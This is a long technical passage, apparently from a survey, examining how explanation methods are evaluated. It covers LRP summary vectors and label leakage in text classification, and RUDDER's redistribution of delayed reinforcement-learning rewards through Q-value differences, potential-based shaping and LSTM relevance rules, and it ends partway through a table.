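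Suppose the classifier in the small example has a second class, "medicine", with the opposite weights, (−1, 1). Explaining "medicine" instead of "space" gives "orbit" a relevance of −2 and leaves "the" at 0, so the word-level vector for the same text changes from (4, 0) to (−4, 0). Scaled to length 1, the two vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are as far apart as unit vectors can be. If all words were weighted equally, the sum would be (3, 1) whatever the classifier predicted.

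The element-wise form depends on the class even more directly. For a classifier that simply adds up weighted components, the relevance of component i is wᵢxᵢ(t), so the summary vector is

dᵢ = wᵢ · Σₜ xᵢ(t)²

The sum of squares can't be negative, so the class weight determines the sign of every component and the words determine only its size. Two messages with no words in common would have the same signs, apart from components that are zero, if the classifier assigned them to the same class. In the convolutional network, the gradient replaces wᵢ and varies from word to word, so the signs follow this pattern less closely, but the gradient still depends on the weights of the predicted class. This dependence might be why the element-wise vectors score higher than the word-level ones, although Arras and colleagues' explanation, that they separate the meanings of a word, would also account for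 it.

Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, which removes its sign. In the two-class example, its vector is the same for "space" and "medicine". With twenty classes, the squared gradients differ between classes, so its vectors can still reveal the prediction, but only through the sizes of the weights. Some of LRP's small lead over sensitivity analysis may come from its vectors revealing the predicted class more clearly.

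The support vector machine's vectors can reveal the predicted topic through words unrelated to any topic. Arras and colleagues noticed that in one message the machine gave "the", "is" and "of" strong relevance for or against medicine. Nearly every message contains "the". Apart from its share of the bias, the word's relevance is its tf-idf value times the class weight, so it has the same sign in every message that the machine assigns to a given topic. The component for "the" therefore partly indicates which topic the machine predicted.

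Vectors that encoded only the predicted class would score about as high as the classifier's own accuracy, close to 0.80. All messages with the same prediction would have identical vectors, so a message's neighbours would be a random selection of the messages that got that prediction. About four in five of them would belong to the predicted class, so a vote among ten neighbours would nearly always go to that class. The EPIs for LRP are similar, at 0.8045, 0.8076 and 0.8034 for the networks in element-wise form and 0.7978 for the support vector machine.

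The small excess for the networks is hard to interpret. Leaving out the 25 nearly empty messages could explain at most 0.0027 of it, if the network had got all of them wrong. The rest might reflect information about the words, or the fact that the neighbours come from the same period as the messages to be classified, while the network learned from an earlier period. (It might also be partly chance.)

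The best values of K are also consistent with this. With a single neighbour, the class-naming vector would score only about 0.65, because that neighbour would itself be misclassified about a fifth of the time. It would need a vote among several neighbours to reach 0.80. All the relevance-weighted vectors did best with 6 to 17 neighbours, while tf-idf and equal weights did best with one. This isn't conclusive, since vectors that formed clean clusters by true topic would also benefit from a vote.

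The summary vectors might contain a great deal about the relevant words and score 0.80 for that reason, but the EPI would be about the same if they contained only the predicted class. Samek and Müller's inference from the task score requires a task that can't be done without what a good explanation contains, and the name of a class would be enough for this one. The 12.6-point lead over tf-idf doesn't support the inference either, because tf-idf weights contain nothing from a classifier trained on labelled messages.

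This objection applies only to using the score as a measure of the explanation. Arras and colleagues suggest using the compact vectors to search or display a collection of documents, and vectors that include a good guess at the topic are useful for both purposes.

### Label leakage and the attempts to correct for it

Label leakage occurs when an explanation scores well because it reveals the model's predicted class. Researchers have studied this mostly in other settings, where people or models use an explanation to guess the output.

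Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, looked at explanations written in ordinary sentences. A second model, the simulator, receives a question together with an explanation and tries to predict the first model's answer. If it succeeds, this may be because the explanation was informative, but the question may have been easy or the explanation may have stated the answer. Hase and colleagues deal with easy questions by measuring how much the explanation improves on the question alone. They deal with leakage by checking whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the example counts as leaking. They then calculate the average improvement separately for the leaking and the non-leaking examples, and the final score is the plain average of the two:

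LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ is the improvement on non-leaking examples, and LAS₁ is the improvement on leaking ones. Weighting them equally prevents the larger group from dominating.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator was 90.11 per cent accurate with explanations written by people and 92.31 per cent accurate with explanations from a model that had its own answer as input. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.73 and the model's scored −1.31, so the model's explanations had no measurable benefit beyond giving away the answer.

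Hase and colleagues say that leaking is not always a fault. They estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time for the commonsense questions and about 97 per cent for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. People also seem to like explanations that leak. In the survey by Hase and colleagues, whether an explanation gave away the answer predicted its rating better than any other measure they tried.

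Others doubt that the averaging works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) finds it unclear how averaging solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the label. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that very frequent leakage can cancel the effect of averaging. If 97 per cent of examples leak the label, half of the score depends on the remaining 3 per cent, which is about 300 examples in a test set of 10,000. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes avoiding the problem by giving the second model explanations only during training.

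Ignoring leakage can make figures almost impossible to interpret. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) rates explanations by how much they improve a model's accuracy, without correcting for leakage. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 0.572 without explanations and 0.989 with them. The explanations in that set discuss every candidate answer, so presumably most of them reveal the correct one.

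*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) is the closest theoretical treatment of relevance scores. It covers methods that explain one class at a time, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods give low scores to features that count against the chosen class, so a reader who looks only at the top features misses the evidence against it. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital, but the chance might appear to be 80 per cent if the explanation leaves out "denies" from a note that the patient "denies chest pain".

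Jethani and colleagues prove that if a method explains the true class, the features it ranks highest can predict the label better than the full input. The extra accuracy can only come from the explanation leaking the label. If the method explains the predicted class, this can't happen on average, because the prediction is computed from the input and adds no information to it. The EPI uses predicted classes, so it avoids the worst kind of leakage.

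The proof is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes an ideal predictor that extracts all the information about the label from the input. Nearest neighbours is far from ideal. It reaches 0.62 on plain averages of word vectors, while the network reaches 0.80 on the same messages. Having access to the network's conclusion helps such a weak classifier a lot, even though the text in principle already contained that conclusion.

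Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to explain the model's whole set of class probabilities instead of a single class. One of their methods, SHAP-KL, gives a feature a high score if including it brings the probabilities closer to those the model produces from the complete input. Features that are evidence against the predicted class therefore count too. They call such methods distribution-aware and compared three of them with seven that explained only the predicted class. They revealed the top features step by step and measured how well a separate model predicted the label from them.

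A distribution-aware method scored best on retinal photographs, by a clear margin, and on heart recordings, by very little. On hospital discharge summaries, the only text dataset of the three, LIME and a variant of SHAP tied for the best score at −0.614, and SHAP-KL scored −0.618 (closer to zero is better). The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign yet that distribution-aware methods improve results on text.

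### The class name as a baseline

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran a control close to the one the EPI lacks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, they re-examined ConSim, a 2025 test in which a language model, the simulator, is given examples of a text classifier's predictions with explanations and has to predict how the classifier will label new texts. Many of the explanations are lists of concepts that the classifier associates with each class.

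They first found that the explanations changed the simulator's predictions only slightly. They suspect that the simulator mostly classifies the text itself, but their evidence doesn't rule out that it also uses the explanations. They had chosen texts that the classifier got right half the time, so a simulator that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, which means they predicted many of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it. The content of the explanation often made little difference to the score. In a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the dentist class by words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another by words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on average.

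To prevent this, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as Class_0. The simulator must then infer what Class_0 stands for from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, which gives each class its own name as its only concept. For surgeons, the explanation of Class_0 is "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it scored higher than every other concept method in all anonymised versions of the test. They recommend including such a baseline whenever class names are hidden. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, since a synonym would reveal the same thing.

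The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, and Poché and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently. This caveat matters less for the EPI because its second classifier is even simpler than the simulators.

The same baseline would be easy to add to the EPI. Each message would get a vector of twenty numbers, with a 1 for the predicted topic and 0 for the others, and an explanation would get credit only for scoring higher than this baseline. On the published figures, the best network would beat it by about half a percentage point.

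Poché and colleagues also recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes. In the EPI, the network classified about four-fifths of the messages correctly, and for those the predicted topic is always the right answer. The best network misclassified roughly 1,490 messages. A vector that encoded only the predicted topic would almost always fail on these, so a high score on them would be evidence that the vector contained something else.

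But it wouldn't be evidence of faithfulness. If the network mistook a message about medicine for one about space, a faithful explanation should highlight the words that caused the error, and the summary vector should then lie among those of messages about space. The nearest neighbours would vote for the wrong topic, and the EPI would count this as a failure of the explanation. One could avoid that by using the neighbours to predict the network's output instead of the true topic, but then a vector that encoded only that output would score a perfect 1.

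One solution is to use the explanation only to select words, not to weight them. Rawal and colleagues do something similar in AXE, which uses the explanation to select features but keeps their original values, and Denil and colleagues passed on the selected sentences whole. For the newsgroup messages, one could take the ten most relevant words and add up their vectors with equal weights. The signs and sizes of the weights could then no longer reveal the class, but the choice of words still could, since a method that explains "space" will prefer words about space. Jethani and colleagues describe this one-sided selection. A fair comparison would therefore also need a baseline that picks words typical of the predicted topic without using the explanation.

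## Moving a delayed reward to the steps that caused it

Samek and Müller's other example, RUDDER, assigns contributions to the steps of an episode. Unlike the word scores of a text classifier, these contributions have correct values in theory. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, derived a formula for how much of a delayed reward each step should get, and proved that an agent can learn from simple averages when the reward is divided this way.

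They introduce the problem with a person who repairs and sells pocket watches and has to decide whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known and the repair costs are soon clear, but the delivery costs come later. To use invented numbers, suppose a watch sells for 100 and, on average, repair costs 60 and delivery costs 30. Packing makes up 10 of the delivery cost and depends on the brand, while the other 20 is transport, which depends on snow, traffic and flat tyres. Repairing this brand earns 10 on average, but the profit on any one watch may be far from 10 for reasons unrelated to the brand.

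### Why delay makes learning slow

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions and rewards, with fixed probabilities for the next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set γ to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, and they assume that every episode ends.

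The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect from that point on if it takes the action and then follows its policy. It has two parts:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + κ(s, a)

Here r is the expected immediate reward and κ is the expected sum of all later rewards. In the watch example, r includes the repair costs and κ includes the delivery costs. If the agent knew the Q-values, it could improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. The hard part is estimating κ, and there are two standard ways to do it.

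Monte Carlo methods average the returns from complete episodes. The average is correct in the long run but can be very noisy. If the profit per watch has a standard deviation of 40, it takes 400 sales to estimate the mean with a standard error of 2. Sixteen sales would be enough if the repairer could reduce the standard deviation to 8 by removing the effects of weather and traffic.

Delay spreads this noise over more estimates. For γ = 1, the variance V of the return after an action satisfies

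V(s, a) = Var[r] + Var[q(s′, a′)] + E[V(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The last term passes the variance back from each step to the one before it, so a random reward at the end adds noise to the estimate for every earlier state and action that can lead to it. If each state has three possible predecessors, the noise reaches 3 states one step back, 9 two steps back and 27 three steps back. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of affected states grows exponentially at first, and only linearly once the noise has reached nearly all the states there are. In a grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, they found that the number of high-variance estimates did grow exponentially with the delay.

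Temporal-difference (TD) methods don't wait for the end of the episode. After each step they move the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next step:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[r + q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Using one stored estimate in place of the rest of the episode reduces the noise, but if the stored estimate is wrong, the new estimate is biased. When the only reward comes at the end, its effect on the estimates moves back one step per episode, so the estimates for earlier steps stay wrong until it reaches them.

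The reward signal also weakens as it moves back. If all estimates start at zero, the first update to the estimate i steps before the last is at most αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. With a reward of 10 and α = 0.1, the first update is 1 for the last step and at most 0.00001 for the step five places earlier. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, pass the reward back over many steps at once, but they multiply it by a factor λ at every step. With λ = 0.9, less than one per cent of it is left after 47 steps, the distance between the key on move 3 and the chest on move 50.

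Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that TD methods need exponentially many updates to correct their bias. Delay does slow these methods, but the theorem doesn't show that the slowdown is exponential, because it covers only the first update and later ones are larger. If the agent takes the same route every time, repeating the update rule brings the estimate five steps before the last halfway to its true value after about 57 episodes. Ten steps before the last, it takes about 107, so the growth is roughly linear. Their claim concerns agents that vary their routes and so visit each state less often. Even so, in one of their experiments Q-learning, a TD method, took only about seven times as many episodes when the delay rose from 10 steps to 40.

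### Keeping the return and moving the rewards

RUDDER is designed to make κ zero. If no later rewards are expected, the Q-value equals the expected immediate reward, so the agent doesn't have to propagate later rewards back or average over long futures. The watch repairer could do this by adding the brand's average delivery costs to the repair bill.

A reward redistribution replaces the rewards of a complete episode with others that have the same sum but fall at different steps. It may instead distribute the expected return for that sequence of states and actions, which removes some noise. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both.

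The first theorem is that a redistribution doesn't change which policies are optimal. A policy's expected return is the average return over all sequences of states and actions, weighted by how likely each sequence is. The redistribution doesn't change any sequence's return. It also doesn't change how likely the sequences are, because that is determined by the policy and the transition probabilities, which stay the same. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, so the policies with the highest expected return are the same as before.

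This depends on the discount factor γ being 1. If γ were below 1, moving a reward to an earlier step would make it count for more, and the totals would no longer match.

The theorem applies to good and bad redistributions alike. Splitting each return at random over the steps would leave the optimal policies unchanged, as long as the shares add up to the return. This requirement is as weak as the conservation axiom for relevance scores. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find an optimal policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to one is difficult to prove.

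### A key worth ten points

In a simple example, an episode has ten steps, and at step 2 the agent can take a key or leave it. The episode ends with a reward of 10 if the agent took the key and 0 if it didn't. Nothing else affects the reward. Under its current policy, the agent takes the key half the time.

Before the choice, the expected return is 5. Afterwards it is 10 or 0, and it stays there until the end. A natural way to redistribute the reward is to pay out each change in the expected return when it happens:

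| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 to 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken: original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Key taken: Q-value | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Key taken: redistributed reward | 5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Key left: original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key left: Q-value | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key left: redistributed reward | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the starting reward of 5 at step 1 in every episode. The redistributed rewards add up to 10 with the key and to 0 without it, as they should. After step 1, the remaining reward is +5 or −5 with equal probability, so its expected value is zero. After step 2, no further reward is expected, so κ is zero throughout.

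*Blog post to RUDDER*, an explanation by the method's developers, compares this to a ledger that records how much reward the agent is still due. Whenever the balance changes, the agent gets the difference at once and the ledger returns to zero.

### The right contribution is a difference of Q-values

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is zero after every step. Their second theorem concerns problems where the whole reward comes at the end. It considers redistributions in which the reward at a step depends only on that step and the one before. For a given policy, such a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is

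hₜ = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is the Q-value in the original process, and the Q-value before the first step counts as zero.

An optimal redistribution must have this form, which follows from comparing the expected total return after step t in the two processes. In the original process, no reward has been given yet, so the expected return is q(sₜ, aₜ). In the new process, it is the sum of the contributions so far, h₀ + … + hₜ, plus the expected future reward, which is zero by assumption. A redistribution keeps the return, so these two quantities must be equal. The same holds one step earlier, and subtracting that equation from this one gives hₜ = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

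Conversely, suppose that every reward is such a difference. In the sum of all rewards after step t, the intermediate Q-values cancel, leaving the last Q-value of the episode minus q(sₜ, aₜ). Given sₜ and aₜ, the expected value of the last Q-value is q(sₜ, aₜ), because both are expectations of the same final reward. The expected sum is therefore zero.

If the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success, and a step's correct contribution is the change in that probability.

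This formula provides an answer key for the game and the policy, but it doesn't describe the network that predicts the return. In the terms used for synthetic benchmarks, it is closer to ground truth about the data than about the model. If the network predicts returns poorly, a faithful explanation of it would differ from the formula, and an unfaithful one could happen to agree with it.

The correct contribution also changes with the policy. If the agent learns to take the key 90 per cent of the time, the expected return before the choice rises to 9, so taking the key contributes only +1 and leaving it contributes −9. For an agent that always takes the key, the contribution of taking it is zero and the starting constant is 10. The agent needs the difference between the two actions in order to choose, and that difference is 10 in every case. But someone who read the contribution as a measure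 of the key's importance would conclude from the zero that the key had become irrelevant.

The formula also doesn't divide credit evenly among steps that are equally necessary. Suppose the agent also has to open a door later, and does so half the time when it has the key. The expected return is 2.5 at the start, 5 after taking the key and 10 after opening the door. The key gets 2.5 and the door 5, although the reward requires both. Shapley values, measured against an episode with neither step, would give 5 to each. The Q-value difference gives the door more credit because opening it removes more of the remaining uncertainty.

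The redistributed reward also includes the effects of luck. If snow delays a delivery, the expected profit falls at that moment, and the redistributed reward for that step is negative whatever the driver does. The word "credit" is therefore slightly misleading, since a contribution includes every change in the expected return, even changes the agent did not cause. This does not distort the credit for earlier decisions, because good and bad luck cancel out on average.

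### Rewards that depend on the previous step

The formula for hₜ contains the previous state and action, so the new reward may not be Markov. The agent can take the same action in the same state and get a different reward if its previous step was different.

Suppose an agent chooses between two paths, each of which can lead to a treasure room or an empty room. The first path leads to the treasure room with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. The reward is 10 for an episode that ends in the treasure room and 0 for one that ends in the empty room, so the Q-values of the paths are 8 and 2. An agent that reaches the treasure room by the first path should get a reward of 10 − 8 = 2 there, while one that reaches it by the second should get 10 − 2 = 8.

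Could some other redistribution avoid this? Let x be the expected reward in the treasure room and y the expected reward in the empty room, whichever path the agent took. For the expected future reward to be zero after both paths, we need

0.8x + 0.2y = 0 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0

The only solution is x = y = 0, but then an agent on the first path would collect the same total in both rooms, although the returns are 10 and 0. So no redistribution with Markov rewards can be optimal here. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use essentially this argument, with matrices, to prove that an optimal redistribution generally violates the Markov assumption.

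They therefore use what they call a sequence-Markov decision process, in which the next state still depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may also depend on earlier steps. The only extra history in the formula is the previous step. In the key example, the rewards are still Markov because the Q-value before the choice is always 5.

The drawback of this generality is that the Bellman equation, which links the Q-values of successive steps and underlies TD methods, no longer always holds for the new rewards. The agent does not need the equation if the redistribution is optimal.

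### Q-values as averages of immediate rewards

The third theorem describes what the agent gains. If the redistribution is optimal, the Q-value in the new process is

q_new(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) = q(sₜ, aₜ) − ψ(sₜ)

Here r is the expected redistributed reward at that step, and ψ(sₜ) is an offset that depends on the state but not on the action. The agent can estimate the Q-value by averaging the rewards it gets immediately after the action.

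The first equality holds because the expected future reward is zero. For the second, we average hₜ over all the ways the agent could have arrived, which gives q(sₜ, aₜ) minus the average Q-value of the previous step. The policy chooses an action based only on the current state, so given that state, the action is independent of where the agent came from. The average over previous steps is therefore the same for every action in that state.

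Such an offset doesn't affect the choice between actions. At step 2 of the key example, the original Q-values are 10 and 0, the offset is 5, and the new Q-values are +5 and −5. Taking the key is better by 10 with either set of values. In the treasure room, if the agent chooses the two paths equally often, four out of five arrivals come by the first path. The offset is then 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · 2 = 6.8, which is subtracted from the Q-value of every action available in the room.

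Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that this turns the task into a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a situation, picks an action and immediately gets its whole reward.

The averaging works only if the redistribution is optimal or close to it. If the 10 points for the key were moved to step 7, the optimal policies would stay the same, by the first theorem, but the immediate reward at step 2 would be zero for both actions. An agent that averaged immediate rewards would then never learn to take the key. For such cases, Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose estimating the remaining κ and correcting for it, or using an ordinary learning method on the new rewards. An agent that relies on averages alone is a stricter test of the contributions than one that also estimates future rewards, because estimating future rewards can make up for some of the errors.

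The approach also appears circular, because the optimal redistribution consists of differences between Q-values, which the agent was supposed to learn in the first place. The theorems only move the difficulty of estimating them to RUDDER's return predictor, which learns from complete episodes.

This can still be easier, for two reasons. First, predicting a known outcome from a finished episode is ordinary supervised learning, which deep networks do well. From a record of past deliveries, a network can learn what snow costs and use that for every brand of watch, whereas Monte Carlo estimates would have to average out the effect of snow separately for each brand. Second, *Blog post to RUDDER* emphasises that in many tasks the expected return is flat most of the time and jumps at a few events, such as getting a key or opening a door. A network that recognises those events has most of what it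 needs to predict the return. Neither reason applies to every task. For example, there are no large jumps to find if the expected return changes slightly at each of a thousand steps.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers had been adding extra rewards to help agents learn long before RUDDER. A careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do, for instance by making it worthwhile to collect the bonus over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says how promising it is, and adds

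F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out why this is safe. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because all the potentials in between cancel. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the other term vanishes in an endless discounted task. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Every policy's return then changes by the same constant.

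*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misunderstanding of this result. An agent may collect positive bonuses while walking in a circle, but it can't raise its total return that way. The paper also states that the bonuses lower each optimal Q-value by Φ(s), an offset that depends only on the state, as in RUDDER's third theorem.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other transformation, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may lead to worse policies unless the designer assumes something about the task. RUDDER's redistributions don't contradict this 1999 result, because it applies to bonuses that the designer attaches to transitions without knowing the rewards, whereas a redistribution starts from the return of a finished episode and must match it.

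In practice, shaping adds to the original reward, while RUDDER replaces it. In the key example with γ = 1, suppose a designer assigns a potential of 4 to every state in which the agent holds the key, and 0 to all other states. The agent then gets +4 as soon as it takes the key. At the end, the potential falls back to 0 and the agent gets 10 − 4 = 6. The return is still 10, but 6 of it is still delayed, and a TD method has to carry that part back step by step.

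Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as starting the learner with Q-values based on the potential. A good potential therefore gives the agent better starting Q-values, but the agent must still correct any errors in them through ordinary learning.

The formulas for reward shaping and RUDDER's redistribution are similar, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping methods can't produce an optimal redistribution in general because they keep the original reward. Look-back advice, a variant of shaping, lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. With γ = 1, its bonus is Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). If the potential equals the original Q-value and drops to zero at the end, this bonus is exactly the contribution in RUDDER's second theorem, and the final drop cancels the expected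 value of the delayed reward. In the key example, the agent would get 5, then +5 or −5, and nothing at the end.

A designer who could write down that potential would already know the Q-values and would not need to train an agent. Shaping methods normally use a potential fixed in advance, so most of the delay usually remains. RUDDER estimates the differences from the agent's own episodes and updates them as the policy changes. The quality of the redistribution therefore depends on how well the network predicts the return and how its prediction is divided among the steps.

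## How RUDDER computes the contribution of each step

The network that predicts the return learns from finished episodes while the agent goes on playing. It has to keep learning because the correct contributions change with the agent's policy.

### From stored episodes to new rewards

The network needs episodes with different returns to learn what affects the return. If every episode ended in failure, it could predict 0 every time without error and would learn nothing about the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues guard against this with safe exploration, in which the agent spends part of an episode choosing at random among the actions that don't look too bad. This makes the agent more likely to last until a delayed reward arrives.

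RUDDER keeps the most instructive episodes in a lessons buffer. In the version for Atari games, the buffer holds up to 128 stretches of play, each 512 steps long. Once it is full, a new stretch is added only if it replaces a less important one. A stretch counts as important if the network predicted its return badly and that return is far from the buffer's average. Training uses the badly predicted stretches more often, so the network can practise many times on one lucky episode. Recordings of human experts could also fill the buffer.

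The return predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. After every step t, it outputs gₜ, a prediction of the return for the whole episode. In the Atari version, the training loss gives the squared error of the last prediction ten times the weight of the average squared error over all steps, because by the last step little of the return still depends on chance.

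RUDDER then calculates a contribution hₜ for each step. These contributions add up to the network's prediction, which may differ from the actual return G. To make up the difference, RUDDER pays an extra reward after the last step:

compensation = G − Σₜ hₜ

Suppose that in the key example the network predicts 5 after step 1 and 9 from the moment the agent takes the key. The contributions are 5, then 4, then zeros, which add up to 9. The episode's return was 10, so the agent gets the remaining 1 at the end.

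With the compensation, even a bad network leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but that doesn't make the network useful. A network that always predicted 5 would give the agent 5 at step 1 and +5 or −5 at the end, so the informative part of the reward would still come at the end. The compensation also includes random variation in the reward. If the key led to a reward of 8 or 12 at random, a perfect network would predict 10 and the compensation would be −2 or +2. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that early in training one can't tell this randomness from the network's errors. In some experiments they spread the compensation evenly over all steps, which also spreads the noise.

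On Atari games, RUDDER trusts the network only as far as its predictions are accurate. It rescales returns so that the largest one seen so far is 10, takes the error e of the network's last prediction, and computes

quality = 1 − e/2

with 0 as the minimum. An error of 1 therefore gives a quality of 0.5, and an error of 2 or more gives 0. The agent learns from a weighted average of two signals, one based on the redistributed rewards and the other on the game's original rewards. The quality is the weight of the redistributed rewards. This protects the agent from a bad predictor, but it also means that the agent's score on these games doesn't test the contributions alone.

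### Three ways to split the prediction

RUDDER can in principle use any method that splits an output into contributions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reject sensitivity analysis, mainly because it misses what an action itself contributed. They consider three methods in detail: differences of consecutive predictions, integrated gradients and LRP.

The simplest is to take the change in the prediction at each step:

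hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

The first step's contribution is the first prediction. The contributions sum to the last prediction because all the earlier predictions cancel. If the network has learned to output the expected return given everything up to step t, the contribution hₜ is the difference of Q-values that makes a redistribution optimal.

Computing prediction differences requires no access to the inside of the network. The method is related to Shapley values, but it uses only the order in which the steps happened, whereas Shapley values average over every order in which the features could be added.

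Integrated gradients works on the finished episode. Let x be the complete input, x̃ a reference input such as all zeros, and F(x) the network's prediction. The contribution of input i is

hᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x̃ + u(x − x̃)) du

In practice, a program moves from the reference to the actual input in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input. These products are the contributions, and they add up to F(x) − F(x̃). RUDDER divides the remaining F(x̃) equally among the inputs.

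LRP also works on the finished episode. It passes the last prediction back through the layers and through time. A step's contribution is the sum of the relevances of its inputs.

Integrated gradients and LRP therefore use what happened later in the episode to compute the contribution of an early step. This matters in the version of the key game with a door. The agent needs both the key and the open door to get the 10 points, and it opens the door half the time when it has the key. Let k be 1 if the agent took the key and d be 1 if it opened the door, and suppose the network has learned F = 10kd. The reference is k = d = 0.

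If the agent took the key and opened the door, k and d rise together along the path from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to k is 10u at point u, which averages 5, so the key and the door each get 5. If the agent took the key but didn't open the door, both get 0. The reward for taking the key is either 5 or 0, depending on whether the agent later opens the door. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2.5. With accurate prediction differences, the reward for taking the key is always +2.5, because taking it raises the expected return from 2.5 to 5.

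The average reward is also misleading. Taking the key is worth 5 points more than leaving it, and prediction differences immediately give this difference, with +2.5 for taking it and −2.5 for leaving it. Integrated gradients gives an average of 2.5 for taking it and 0 for leaving it, because the rest of the credit goes to the door. If the agent lost 3 points for picking up the key, averaging these immediate rewards would lead it to wrongly leave the key.

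Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences for much the same reason. A reward that depends on later events isn't Markov, and to the agent it looks like a random reward with high variance. They warn that integrated gradients can make the variance even larger than in the original problem. LRP adds new variance in the same way when it starts from the prediction. If it starts from the actual return, it passes the return's variance back to the earlier steps.

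### Why differences can be better than the predictions

A network that predicts the expected return after every step is in effect estimating Q-values, which an agent could in principle use directly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried this with an LSTM when they began the project four years earlier, and it failed. In a later test, they found that the LSTM's early predictions were still too inaccurate to learn from when RUDDER had already solved the task.

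The differences between consecutive predictions can be right even when the predictions are wrong, because neighbouring predictions tend to have the same error. If the correct predictions are 5, 10 and 10 and the network outputs 2, 7 and 7, every prediction is 3 too low, but the second contribution is still +5 and the third is 0. The first contribution is wrong, but it doesn't affect the choice at step 2.

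This works better with an LSTM than with a feedforward network, which has no memory and must estimate the return from each state alone. After the agent takes the key, a feedforward network might predict returns of 9.3, 8.8 and 9.1 on three successive steps on which nothing happens. The agent would then get rewards of −0.5 and +0.3 for the second and third steps. An LSTM's prediction mostly stays the same until the network stores something new, so an uneventful step usually gets no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede that spurious rewards can still occur, and that LSTMs take time to train and have difficulty with very long sequences.

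The paper published in 2019 computes contributions from prediction differences in its three main artificial tasks and all 52 Atari games, and uses LRP in an additional task, Charge-Discharge. In that task, the agent gets 10 points for discharging a charged system and 1 point for discharging an empty one. It receives the 10 points only at the end of the episode. The best policy alternates between charging and discharging.

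Samek and Müller cite the preprint of June 2018 instead. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, credit the 2018 work with one of the rules for applying LRP to LSTMs, so relevance propagation was part of RUDDER before the 2019 publication. But a reader who comes to RUDDER from a discussion of LRP could easily miss that its main published results are evidence about prediction differences and show little about how well LRP's scores would serve an agent.

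### Relevance at the gates of an LSTM

An LSTM updates each memory cell by the formula

cₜ = iₜ · zₜ + fₜ · cₜ₋₁

Here cₜ is the content of the cell after step t, and zₜ is the new signal, which the network computes from the current input and its previous output. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ are numbers between 0 and 1. The input gate controls how much of the new signal enters the cell, and the forget gate controls how much of the old content stays. An output gate controls how much of the content the rest of the network receives.

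LRP's proportional rule can divide relevance between the two terms of this sum, but each term is a product of a gate and a signal. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways to split a product's relevance between the gate and the signal. In the table, a and b are the weighted sums for the gate and the signal, before the network squashes them into their final range.

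| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | 1 |
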